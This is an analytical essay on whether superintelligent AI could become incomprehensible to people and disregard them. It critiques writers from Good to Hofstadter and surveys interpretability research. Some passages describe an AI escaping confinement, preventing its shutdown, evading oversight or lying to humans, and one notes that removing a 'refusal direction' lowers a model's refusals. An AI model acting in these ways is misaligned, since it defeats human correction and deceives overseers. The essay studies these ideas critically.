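# Whether superintelligent AI could become opaque to humans and lose any place for them in its worldview

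## The argument and where it comes from

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such a mind is hypothetical, and almost everyone who uses the word today is thinking of artificial intelligence. Writers on the subject have long worried about whether people could understand such a system and whether it would care about them. Some combine the two worries, arguing that a superintelligent AI would think and act so far beyond human comprehension that people could neither follow nor correct it, and that people would matter so little in its picture of the world that it might ignore them or wipe them out.

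The usual illustration is that a dog cannot understand quantum mechanics. A dog can live with a physicist for years and learn the sound of her car and the hour of its walk, but neither more time nor a better teacher would help it understand her work. On this view, people would be similarly unable to understand a superintelligence. The pairing of a dog with quantum mechanics is widely repeated and has no clear first author. Older printed versions use a dog without the physics, or use chimpanzees, squirrels or cockroaches instead.

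### The six steps

Spelled out, the argument has six steps:

1. The gap in ability between the AI and people grows very large.
2. People can no longer understand what the AI does.
3. They therefore can no longer judge it or correct it.
4. The AI's worldview has no place for humans that gives them weight.
5. The AI disregards them.
6. Disregard ends in their elimination.

"Worldview" here means the set of things and categories a mind uses to describe the world, which philosophers call its ontology. "Disregard" means acting without giving human interests any weight, whether or not the AI intends harm. "Oversight" means people's ability to judge what an AI does and to correct it, which they lose at step 3.

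Step 1 treats ability as something like a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) disputes this, arguing that AI is likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. I don't think this defeats the argument, since a huge gap in a few important domains might be enough.

The "therefore" in step 3 depends on the unstated premise that judging a thing requires understanding it. That is sometimes true, but someone who knows nothing about locks can still tell whether a new key opens the door. With a course of medical treatment, the patient may find out too late whether it was the right one. Writers who combine steps 2 and 3 don't show that an AI's actions would be more like the treatment than the key.

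A second slide is from step 2 ("it is beyond us") to step 4 ("we are beneath it"). What people can grasp about the AI doesn't show what the AI wants. A girl who cannot follow her mother's work as a tax lawyer learns nothing from that about whether her mother loves her. Steps 5 and 6 also tend to merge. Most hikers disregard ants and most of the ants survive, but a builder who disregards ants pours concrete over them. A complete argument has to explain what besides disregard separates these cases, and why a superintelligence would resemble the builder.

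Each step that could fail makes the whole argument less certain. If each of the six steps had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, and it is not the chance of the final outcome, because the later steps do not depend on the second. An AI whose every move people could follow might still give them no weight, and might still kill them. A weak early step therefore makes this route to extinction less likely but does not affect other routes. Incomprehensibility, indifference and lethality seem to be separate properties that each need their own argument.

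### What people might fail to understand

"Opaque" can mean at least three things when people apply it to an AI.

Opacity of internals means that people cannot say what the states inside a system represent. Human brains are opaque in this way. If a friend says she ordered soup because she was cold, that is a good explanation, but nobody could have learned it from the firing of her neurons.

Opacity of reasons means that people cannot understand why a system made a particular choice. For example, a navigation app might send a driver off the motorway and through a village. The driver understands the instruction and can see afterwards whether the trip was quick, but doesn't know why the app chose that route.

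Opacity of results goes further, in that people cannot understand what a system has produced or is doing even when someone explains it. A four-year-old whose parents are signing a mortgage is in this position. The parents can say that the bank is lending them money for the house, and the child can repeat this, but the child cannot understand interest, default or how long thirty years is.

The dog comparison is about opacity of results, the last and strongest kind. Evidence for one of the other kinds does not establish it. In the soup example, we can understand the friend's lunch even though we cannot see inside her head. Step 2 in its full form needs opacity of results, so pointing out that nobody can read an AI's internal states supports only a weaker claim.

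### What place people might have

Step 4 is similarly ambiguous, because humans can have a place in an AI's worldview in different ways. The AI may model them in detail without giving their interests any weight, as a burglar does with a family whose house he has watched for a month.

It may value them, as things that it cares about. Parents value a newborn who does nothing for them and costs them their sleep.

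Or the AI may depend on humans as a shopkeeper depends on customers. He treats even the ones he cannot stand decently for as long as he needs them.

Any one of these can hold without the others, and only the last two give any weight to people. An AI that needed people would have a reason to keep them alive for as long as it needed them, though perhaps not a reason to treat them well. Step 4 requires only that the AI see people as the burglar sees the family. That is a weaker and more plausible claim than the phrase "no place for humans in its worldview" suggests, since the phrase implies a mind in which people do not figure at all.

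### From Good to Hofstadter

The mathematician Irving John Good set out the first step of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He was fairly hopeful about understanding the first such machine. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought his "subassembly" theory, a modification of Hebb's theory that the brain works through assemblies of cells, would partly explain its behaviour. He doubted that he could predict how its successors would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them all, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This doubt is closest to opacity of internals, and it applies from the second generation onward.

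Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which is roughly the reverse of step 6. In a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, he argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design better machines still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition is odd because the instructions would come from the machine that people want to control, and anyone who accepts step 2 will wonder how people could check them. In a 1959 lecture, Good had already named the two extremes, utopia and the extermination of the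 human race. He thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. On that account, extinction depends on the machines' aims and hardly at all on whether people can understand them.

Edward Fredkin added the idea that humans might be unable to follow what such AIs say to each other. He worked at MIT on Project MAC, an early computing project, and MIT News, quoting *The New York Times*, remembered him as a pioneer in artificial intelligence and a "maverick theorist". In *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history of the field, he imagines two AIs, Sam and George, placed side by side to exchange data as fast as possible. A visitor knocks on Sam and asks what they are talking about. Before the visitor has finished the question, Sam has told George more than all the people who ever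 lived said in their lives, so Sam can only answer, "Things in general." Taken literally, the claim is extreme, since a hundred billion people at a few hundred million words each would come to tens of quintillions of words. Fredkin's point about speed and volume would hold with a much smaller number, but he gives no reason to think that any single sentence of Sam's would baffle a person who had time to read it.

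Fredkin had put the conclusion more flatly in 1977, when he told *The New York Times* that in the distant future "we won't know what computers are doing, or why", a remark quoted in the newspaper's obituary of him. He also told McCorduck that AIs would eventually have independent goals, and that people couldn't rely on pulling the plug, since a machine that smart could make sure nobody did. So Fredkin accepted something like the first three steps of the argument but rejected the last. He said intelligent machines would be no more interested in dominating people than people are in dominating chimpanzees or taking nuts from squirrels. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has since argued similarly that AIs will lose interest in us. The squirrel comparison is less reassuring than Fredkin meant it to be, because people have destroyed squirrels' habitat by cutting down forests, even though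 they had no interest in the nuts.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the fullest of the early statements. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because old models of the world would stop working at that point. He reported that science-fiction writers had noticed this first. They "felt an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future.

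The image of the wall concerns prediction, and failing to predict something is different from failing to understand it. A reader of detective novels may not know who did it until the last chapter and then follow the solution without trouble. Damien Broderick (2012), another science-fiction writer, was also writing about prediction when he asked in *Terrible Angels* what would follow if Vinge were right about accelerating technology. He answered that there would be no pattern of reasonable expectation to map, "merely—opacity", meaning that the future would be opaque to people looking ahead to it. Neither image gives much support to step 2.

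Vinge made a better argument for that step when he disputed a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to confine superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves locked up at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. One hour for the masters is then more than a century for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. He called a mind that is human in kind and merely fast "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would differ in quality. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The implied answer is no. If that is right, and if a mind could stand above the human mind as the human mind stands above the dog's, more time would not help people close the gap. This claim about the opacity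 of results goes well beyond anything in Fredkin's story of Sam and George.

Vinge was less definite about the later steps than his reputation suggests. The abstract of his paper goes directly from the technology for superhuman intelligence to the end of the human era "shortly after". He was more careful in the body of the paper. He did describe the change as an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", a strong form of step 3, and he thought that no rules strict enough to bind such a mind would survive competition from people building less restricted ones. But he listed physical extinction as "one possibility", and perhaps not the most frightening one. He told readers to think of the various ways in which people relate to animals. He also allowed that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one with a violent evolutionary history. A character in his novel *Marooned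 in Realtime* (1986) believes that the goals of a vanished humanity had passed beyond understanding, but calls it "absurd" to name that time the Extinction.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, came to the argument late and reluctantly. In Quartz's *Q&A* (2017) he denied that the AI of the day was intelligent, giving the example of Google Translate turning a maid who brought in the soup into a maid who "entered the soup". But he feared a possible future in which computers left human thought "in the dust" and people were to computers "as cockroaches or fleas are to us". By 2023 he no longer thought that future was remote. He said in a podcast interview that AI might soon eclipse humanity, perhaps in five years and perhaps in twenty, though he admitted that he had no way of knowing. He used the cockroach comparison again, this time to say that AI would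 become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. Asked what terrified him, he said it was not clear that the systems would destroy humanity, though it was conceivable, and that otherwise humanity would become a very small phenomenon beside them.

None of these writers argues for all six steps in order. Fredkin, Vinge and Hofstadter come closest to asserting that AI will be beyond understanding, but Fredkin treats extinction as unlikely, Vinge as possible and Hofstadter as conceivable. Readers have assembled the full argument from parts, and the links between the steps have had less attention than the first and last steps.

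### Two directions of the comparison

In comparisons with animals, only the less intelligent side fails to understand the other, though people who use these comparisons seldom mention this. The physicist understands the dog fairly well, even though it does not understand her. She knows when it is hungry and what frightens it. Her vet knows why it limps, which the dog does not, and biologists can describe scents that no human has ever smelled.

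If the comparison holds, we should therefore expect a superintelligence to understand people, probably better than they understand themselves in some respects. Its picture of the world would include people in detail, so step 4 can't mean that they would drop out of it altogether. Step 4 has to rest instead on the claim that the AI would neither value people nor need them. The dog example is weak support for that claim, since many owners are devoted to a dog that doesn't understand what they do all day.

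The cockroach is a better example for the pessimist. Entomologists know a great deal about cockroaches, and some of that knowledge has gone into making better poison. Neither dogs nor cockroaches understand people, yet people treat them very differently, so the lack of understanding cannot explain the difference in treatment. It is relevant to step 2, which depends on whether there are thoughts that no explanation could make people understand, as there are for dogs.

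## Whether some thoughts are beyond human understanding

Something could be beyond human understanding in principle or in practice. It is beyond us in principle if no amount of time, tools or teaching would let a human mind grasp it, as a dog cannot grasp what an electron is. It is beyond us in practice if a person could grasp it eventually, but would need more time, memory or money than anyone has. People who compare us to dogs are claiming a limit in principle, but most of the good arguments support only a limit in practice.

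### Mysteries and closed minds

The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1970s that some things are beyond human understanding in principle. He distinguishes problems, which fall within human cognitive capacities, from mysteries, which do not. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, an excerpt from a book of conversations, he gives the example of a rat in a maze. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but nobody will ever train one to turn right at every prime number, because it doesn't have the concept of a prime number and there is no way to give it one. Chomsky sees no reason why humans should be exempt from such limits.

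He adds that abilities bring limits with them. The build that lets people run a hundred metres also stops them from flying, and whatever in the human mind makes quantum theory possible may rule out understanding something else. A mind could have infinitely many thoughts and still miss whole kinds of thought. Pierre Jacob's *What Kind of Creatures Are We?*, a review of Chomsky's book of the same name, quotes him as saying that English "is infinite, but doesn't include Greek".

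Chomsky attributes human science to a "science-forming faculty" that supplies a limited stock of hypotheses, much as he thinks an inborn grammar limits which languages a child can pick up. Jacob doubts the parallel because children learn to speak without lessons, whereas people have to be taught scientific theories, which scientists develop by arguing in public. Even if each scientist has such a faculty, it may not limit what scientists can understand together.

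The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more generally that every finite cognitive system has some built-in structure that constrains what it can represent. So there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think", and Fodor called the idea of a mind without such bounds "just incoherent". Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) summarise his argument in *The end of science?* before attacking the whole tradition. The argument doesn't depend on evolution or brains, so it implies that there would also be thoughts that a superintelligence could not think. But it doesn't establish where anybody's limits are, so the AI's thoughts could all lie within the human range or mostly lie outside it.

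In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn gave the idea its usual name, cognitive closure. He defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. Closure is relative to the type of mind, so some things closed to a rat are open to a monkey, and some things closed to a monkey are open to us.

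McGinn illustrates this with a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, and he suggests that dogs and monkeys may have minds like that. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never understand the physics that explains what it sees. It might still notice that something needed explaining, but it would stay puzzled for good. McGinn thinks people are in this position over how the brain produces consciousness, and that they may be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity.

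McGinn's evidence is partly the long record of failure to solve the problem, which he calls "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and partly how deeply the problem baffles people. He also argues that introspection could never supply the missing concept. Even if he is right about consciousness, it's unclear how much this tells us about AI. To follow what an AI is doing, people need to understand things like a drug, a contract or a change to the power grid, and he gives no reason to think they can't. He allows that people may be barely able to understand even the more arcane parts of quantum theory. His argument applies most directly to an AI's experiences, if it has any, because he holds that nobody can conceive of a kind of experience they have never had. On his view, people cannot conceive of what echolocation is like for a bat, though zoologists understand quite well how bats use it to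 catch moths.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers, meaning that a human could in principle understand anything that any being can explain. He accepts that minds can differ in speed and memory, but says people can use machines to make up for a shortage of either. He denies that any being could surpass human understanding the way humans surpass that of dogs.

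The usual support for this comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that, given the right program, could carry out any computation that any other machine of its kind could. He based it on a person calculating on paper by following rules one step at a time. AIs run on digital computers, and a patient person with enough paper could carry out every step that a digital computer takes, so no computation is closed to people in the way that the prime-number maze is closed to the rat.

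This falls short of Deutsch's conclusion, because people can carry out steps without understanding them. Many schoolchildren do long division for years without knowing why it works. Someone who worked through an AI's program by hand would get the AI's answer but might not understand it any better than before. Deutsch also has to assume that understanding is itself a computation, and that a human brain could always come to perform it without relying on paper. He may be right, but Turing's proof is about what machines can output. Deutsch's assumption is a conjecture about minds, which Fodor could have rejected without disputing the proof.

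Boudry and colleagues more cautiously suggest that other animals may be limited like an adding machine, which can do only what it was built to do, while humans with their tools may be more like a universal computer, which fails only at tasks that demand infinite resources. Their main evidence is historical. They imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago, find creatures whose brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and conclude that these creatures will never understand curved space-time or wave functions. The aliens would have been wrong because, although human biology has not changed much since then, people developed writing, mathematics and scientific instruments and learned to pool their knowledge.

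They also point out that "closed" can mean either lacking an accurate theory of some part of the world or having one but being unable to grasp it intuitively. Their example of the second is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can count its edges and work out its symmetries, but they probably cannot picture it the way everyone can picture a cube.

Quantum mechanics is also a failure of the second kind, so it is an awkward choice for the dog comparison. Unlike the dog, the physicist has a theory, and it makes extremely accurate predictions, though Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel prize for work on it, said that nobody understands it. The physicist's grasp also improves with practice, and experts can often sense that a result is wrong before doing the full calculation. If an AI's work left people in the physicist's position, they would be uncomfortable but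 still far better off than the dog.

Boudry and colleagues think that anyone who declares something a permanent mystery should have to show that no combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would help. McGinn can't meet that standard. But Deutsch can't show that tools will always be enough, either, and Boudry and colleagues accept that people may never fully comprehend some theories. If human knowledge has a limit, they expect each step toward it to take more effort than the one before, with no definite point at which progress becomes impossible.

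### A proof of a billion lines

A proof can be within human understanding in principle and still be too long for any one person to understand. Suppose an AI proves a theorem in a billion lines, each of which a good student could follow. Reading one line per second would take about 32 years without a break, or 95 years at eight hours a day.

Reading speed may not be the worst of it. Line 900,000,000 might depend on something in line 12, which the reader saw more than 28 years earlier. A thousand readers could share the work and finish in about 35 working days, but each of them would have seen only a thousandth of the proof. Boudry and colleagues would call this collective understanding, and they give the example of the Higgs boson, where probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery. The comparison is fair up to a point. In the case of the Higgs boson, though, many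 physicists know how the parts fit together, and a billion-line proof might have no outline short enough for anyone to learn. It also might have a very short one. If the proof checks a billion separate cases in the same way, a single sentence describes it. So the length of a proof doesn't settle whether people can understand it. (Software can check such a proof in either case, but then people would know that the theorem was true without knowing why.)

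Working through an AI's program on paper would be slower still. A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, might contain a hundred billion adjustable numbers. By a standard estimate, it would then do about two hundred billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word it writes. At one operation a second, a person would need more than six thousand years to produce the first word.

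The technology writer Kevin Kelly notes in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. He uses this point against people who expect silicon to reproduce human thinking, but it also counts against the argument from pen and paper. If understanding an AI's plan would take 300 years of study, nobody could use that understanding to decide whether to stop the plan this week.

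A limit in practice is therefore enough for step 2 of the argument, the claim that people can no longer understand what the AI does. But it is less stable than a limit in principle, because mathematicians find shorter proofs, and people invent better notation and train more specialists. Most importantly, people seldom need to follow every line of a proof. To show that an AI's plan is beyond human understanding in practice, one would have to show that no shorter account of it keeps the parts that matter.

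### Yampolskiy's impossibility results

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to show two limits on human understanding of AI. The first, unexplainability, is that for certain decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation. He says that some decisions of a superintelligence will never be explainable, "even in principle".

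His main example is an AI that decides mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. It could report all hundred facts and its network's weights, which would be accurate but useless to the applicant. Or it could name the one or two facts that mattered most. The applicant could follow that explanation, but it would be inaccurate, because the other facts also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

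Yampolskiy uses description length to turn the example into an impossibility result. The exact measure of something's description length, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have a very short description, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself.

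There are 2ᴺ strings of exactly N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ⁻¹, counting the empty string), so at least one N-bit string has no shorter description. By the same count, fewer than one string in five hundred can be shortened by ten bits or more. Yampolskiy encodes each decision, together with the model and data behind it, as a whole number. He concludes that some decisions can't be compressed without losing information, so the only fully accurate explanation would be a copy of the model.

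The mathematics is correct, but it covers all possible strings, nearly all of which are noise. An AI makes good decisions because it has learned regularities in the world, and regularities make things compressible. The argument doesn't show that any decision an AI would actually make is incompressible.

Description length is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. Yampolskiy himself quotes a paper's point that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information but not how complex it is to understand. A record of a million coin tosses can't be described much more briefly than by listing every toss, yet there is nothing in it to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine which first move is best, but nobody has been able to work out which move that is.

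Yampolskiy supports the conclusion with the Comprehensibility Theorem of the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, Charlesworth says the theorem implies that no agent, artificial or natural, can meet a rigorous, deductive standard for comprehending itself. Yampolskiy infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself. That may be right, but step 2 is about whether people can understand the AI, and they might understand it even if it doesn't understand itself. The theorem also applies to humans, who can explain a good deal about themselves without meeting the deductive standard.

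Yampolskiy also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs, and since some true conjectures have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But a program reaches a decision in a finite number of steps, and a list of those steps proves that it reached that decision. The list may be far too long to read, which is the same problem as with the billion lines. There might be no proof that the decision was right, but in that case the AI doesn't have one either.

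The greatest difficulty with Yampolskiy's test is that it demands full accuracy. When a forecaster says that it rained because warm, wet air rose over the hills and cooled, she leaves out the position of every molecule. Her explanation fails the test, and so would any other explanation of the weather that a person could follow. Explanations of human choices fail too. Yampolskiy himself notes that people can't explain how they recognise a face, and that patients in split-brain experiments make up reasons for what they have done. He takes this as support, because it suggests that unexplainability affects all sufficiently complex minds. But the weather and other people are unexplainable in the same sense, and people live with both by using explanations that leave out nearly everything. Unexplainability therefore can't be what would make a superintelligence especially dangerous.

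His mortgage example raises a better question about whether the explanation leaves out something people need. If income and debt settle 95 of every 100 applications, naming them is a good explanation for most purposes. But if the AI also gives weight to postcode, and postcode in that city correlates with race, the short explanation omits the one thing a regulator would want to know. She doesn't need all hundred facts to find this out, but she needs some way to look for it. Whether she has one depends on the system and the tools available, so we can't determine it from an impossibility theorem.

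When he discusses superintelligence, Yampolskiy describes a practical limit on human understanding. He compares people to simple automata, which can't recognise some languages that more powerful machines can, but concedes that given infinite time, humans and superintelligent systems would in theory belong to the same class.

### Better prediction and less understanding

A more recent attempt bases the limit on physics. Xiu Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, argues that as an AI's predictions approach the best the environment allows, "interpretability for a fixed observer must strictly decrease". Li, who works at ByteDance, starts from Landauer's principle, according to which erasing a bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat. A mind with a limited power supply can therefore process only so much information per second. Li calls the resulting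 bound the Semantic Constant, B, and sets it at roughly

B ≈ P·Δt / (k·T·ln 2),

where P is the mind's maximum power, Δt the time taken, k Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. A change in the world that takes more than B bits to describe is too complex for that mind to grasp as a single meaning. A superintelligence with a much larger B could grasp it, while people would see only an opaque process.

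The abstract claims a proof of this limit, but the paper introduces B as a postulate. The human bound is also implausibly high. Li bases it on the brain's power use of about 20 watts. At body temperature, Landauer's minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so the formula allows a person nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. A proof of a billion lines, at a hundred characters a line, is about 8 × 10¹¹ bits. If heat set the limit on human understanding, a person could take in the whole proof about eight billion times in one second, so something else must limit us long before thermodynamics does.

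The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that Li states but doesn't defend. The first is that the observer is fixed, which excludes the new tools, notation and teaching that Boudry and colleagues rely on. The second is that the AI's strategy is "algorithmically irreducible", in which case, Li writes, no chain of human-sized steps leads to it. Li gives no reason to expect that the strategy would be irreducible. Li's evidence is a single move that experts at first took for a mistake, played by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go.

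Prediction and understanding have often improved together. Kepler's ellipses predicted the positions of the planets better than the older systems of circles on circles, and they were simpler. Li's own paper opens by observing that physicists can predict how a gas will expand without following any of its molecules. There may well be domains where the last bit of accuracy comes only from a mass of detail that nobody can summarise, but people would have to discover them case by case. Li also thinks that people could still check whether the AI had succeeded. If true, this would count against step 3, the claim that people who can't understand the AI can't judge it.

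### What dogs lack

These arguments leave the dog comparison with little theoretical support, but it is still strongly intuitive. The gap between dogs and people is enormous, and it's natural to think that a similar gap could separate people from a superintelligent AI.

But the gap may be so large because dogs lack language and writing. The physicist can't even tell her dog that there is something to learn, because it has no language. Without writing, each dog has to start more or less where its mother did. Vinge was surely right that a dog's mind would gain no human insight from a thousand years of running at high speed. Human minds, running at ordinary speed, got from Newton's *Principia* to quantum mechanics in about 240 years, apparently because people can pass explanations to each other and keep them.

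If so, dogs and people are on opposite sides of a threshold, and a superintelligence would be on the same side as people. It could put its ideas into words, draw diagrams, set exercises and answer questions about whatever people found confusing, none of which would help the physicist teach her dog. It would presumably be a better teacher than any human.

There might be a second threshold. A dog has no idea that it lacks language, and Chomsky could reply that people would be equally unaware of whatever they lack. No argument can rule that out, but the mere possibility isn't evidence that such a threshold exists. The best candidate is probably memory. Yampolskiy contrasts the seven or so items that people can hold in short-term memory with the trillion that a machine might hold. Paper can store a trillion items, but a person can still look at only a few at a time. If some insight requires seeing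 at once how ten thousand things fit together, a person might confirm every connection on paper and never see the pattern. People partly get around this limit by grouping things, as readers do when they see words instead of letters. Nobody has shown whether grouping can work for every pattern.

A good teacher also has to be willing to teach. Yampolskiy notes that parents might tell a five-year-old that babies come from a seed and an egg, and a younger child that the stork brings them. The stork story is a lie, not a simplification, but the younger child can't tell which he has been given. An AI could likewise tailor its lies to a particular listener's limits. Its aims might then keep people from understanding something they were capable of understanding.

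### No single ladder

All versions of the dog comparison put dogs, people and AI on one scale. Yampolskiy uses IQ as the scale and predicts that people would be unable to understand any concept requiring an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score ranks a person against other people, so it is hard to say what it would mean for a concept to require a particular score.

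Kelly, writing on The Technium, denies that there is a single scale of intelligence. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a squirrel, a parrot, a gorilla and an octopus. The squirrel can remember where it has put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is hopeless at most of what humans are good at. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel give a more careful argument. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no correct way to weigh them against each other, so equally reasonable sets of weights would give very different scores.

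If they are right, "as far above us as we are above dogs" has no definite meaning. That is a serious problem for the comparison, but it does much less to show that people would understand such an AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that octopuses are harder for us to understand than dogs are, and that it's hard even to say what an octopus's goals are. Octopus minds evolved separately from ours and work differently, and few people think octopuses are hard to understand because they are cleverer than we are. An AI would be stranger still, since it doesn't share even the need to eat and mate, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that people will easily fail to understand what it is doing. Kelly seems to agree, since his list of possible minds includes one that uses quantum computing and whose logic people cannot understand.

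Existing programs that label pictures provide a modest example. They sometimes mislabel a picture after a change too small for any person to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showing that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Many researchers had taken the errors as a sign that the programs had learned nothing real. The programs are no better than a child at most things, but in these cases nobody can follow their reasons just by looking at the pictures. An AI could therefore be baffling in some areas and easy to follow in others long before anyone would call it superintelligent.

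## How much of a present AI system can be put into human terms

When people can't follow a program's reasons from its inputs and outputs, as with the mislabelled pictures, they can still look inside it. Engineers can read every number in a language model, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but working out what the numbers mean is hard. Training sets them by repeating one simple adjustment an enormous number of times and keeping whatever works, so nobody chooses them. The internals of present systems, and often their reasons too, are therefore opaque at first, and researchers have to work backwards to something a person would recognise.

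### Where a network keeps a concept

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it holds a list of typically several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes the list through dozens of layers. Each layer does some arithmetic on the list and adds the result to it. At the first layer, the activations record little more than which token it is. The layers in between transform them so that, at the last layer, multiplying them by a fixed table gives a score for every token that could come next.

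A single activation usually means little by itself. A concept is more often a pattern across many activations, which can be described as a direction in a space with one dimension per activation. The classic example comes from Word2Vec, an early program that turned words into lists of numbers, where king − man + woman ≈ queen. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reviews many later findings. In some chat models, one direction largely controls refusal. Removing it makes the model refuse far fewer requests, and adding it makes the model refuse more. Weekdays and months lie on circles, which models use to answer questions like what day comes four days after Friday. Networks can also store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, so researchers can't simply label each activation with a concept.

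The standard way to look for a concept in a model is to train a probe. To test whether a model represents truth, for example, researchers record its activations on true and false statements and train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier also works on new statements, the activations carry the information, but the model might not use it. To check, researchers have to change the activations along the direction the classifier found and see whether the output changes to match.

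A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to break activations down into a few features from a large dictionary, partly avoid this problem because nobody has to name the features beforehand. But someone still has to look at the texts that activate each feature and guess what it stands for.

### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that it could put into words. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the company Anthropic. They calculated how a small nudge to the activations at one layer would change the final layer, both at that token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. In symbols,

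J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and over positions t ≤ t′,

where h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t. Multiplying a list of activations by J_ℓ, and then by the table the model uses at its last layer, gives a ranking of the words that those activations dispose the model to say. The averaging separates what the model is ready to say if the occasion arises from what it is about to say in one particular sentence. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It assigns a direction to every token in the model's vocabulary, and the J-space consists of whatever can be built from a small number of those directions, usually 25 or fewer.

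Researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across fifty such two-step questions, a swap changed the answer to match the substituted word 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, first 21, then 42, then 49 rose to the top of the lens's ranking at successive layers.

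The lens can only produce words, so its output will look verbal regardless. The swaps are much better evidence, because if "spider" had been a misreading, swapping it for "ant" probably wouldn't have produced the right number of legs for an ant.

The J-space, the part of the activations that people can read, never accounts for more than 10 per cent of their variance, but variance is a poor guide to importance. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of various concepts into a J-space part, with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder with the rest. They scaled the two parts to equal size and used each to try to change which item the model would name when asked to think of, say, a sport. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder.

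Much competent behaviour bypasses the J-space, though. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, but numbers appeared in the lens only when someone asked how long a line was.

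Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, leaving alone the words the model was about to say. When they did this across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still answer multiple-choice questions and classify the sentiment of a sentence about as well as before. According to Anthropic's summary, the model doesn't need the J-space to speak fluently, use correct grammar or recall simple facts. Similarly, most native English speakers would never say "a red big car", but few could explain why.

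The contents of the other nine-tenths of the variance are less clear. Gurnee and colleagues checked with sparse autoencoders and found that most of the features outside the J-space concerned grammar and low-level bookkeeping. This is some evidence that there isn't a deeper level of foreign thought there, but it relies on labels from another imperfect tool. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces mostly noise. Even in the middle layers, the researchers "cannot make sense of" some readings, and they don't know whether these are noise, concepts with no one-word name, or real content they are failing to recognise.

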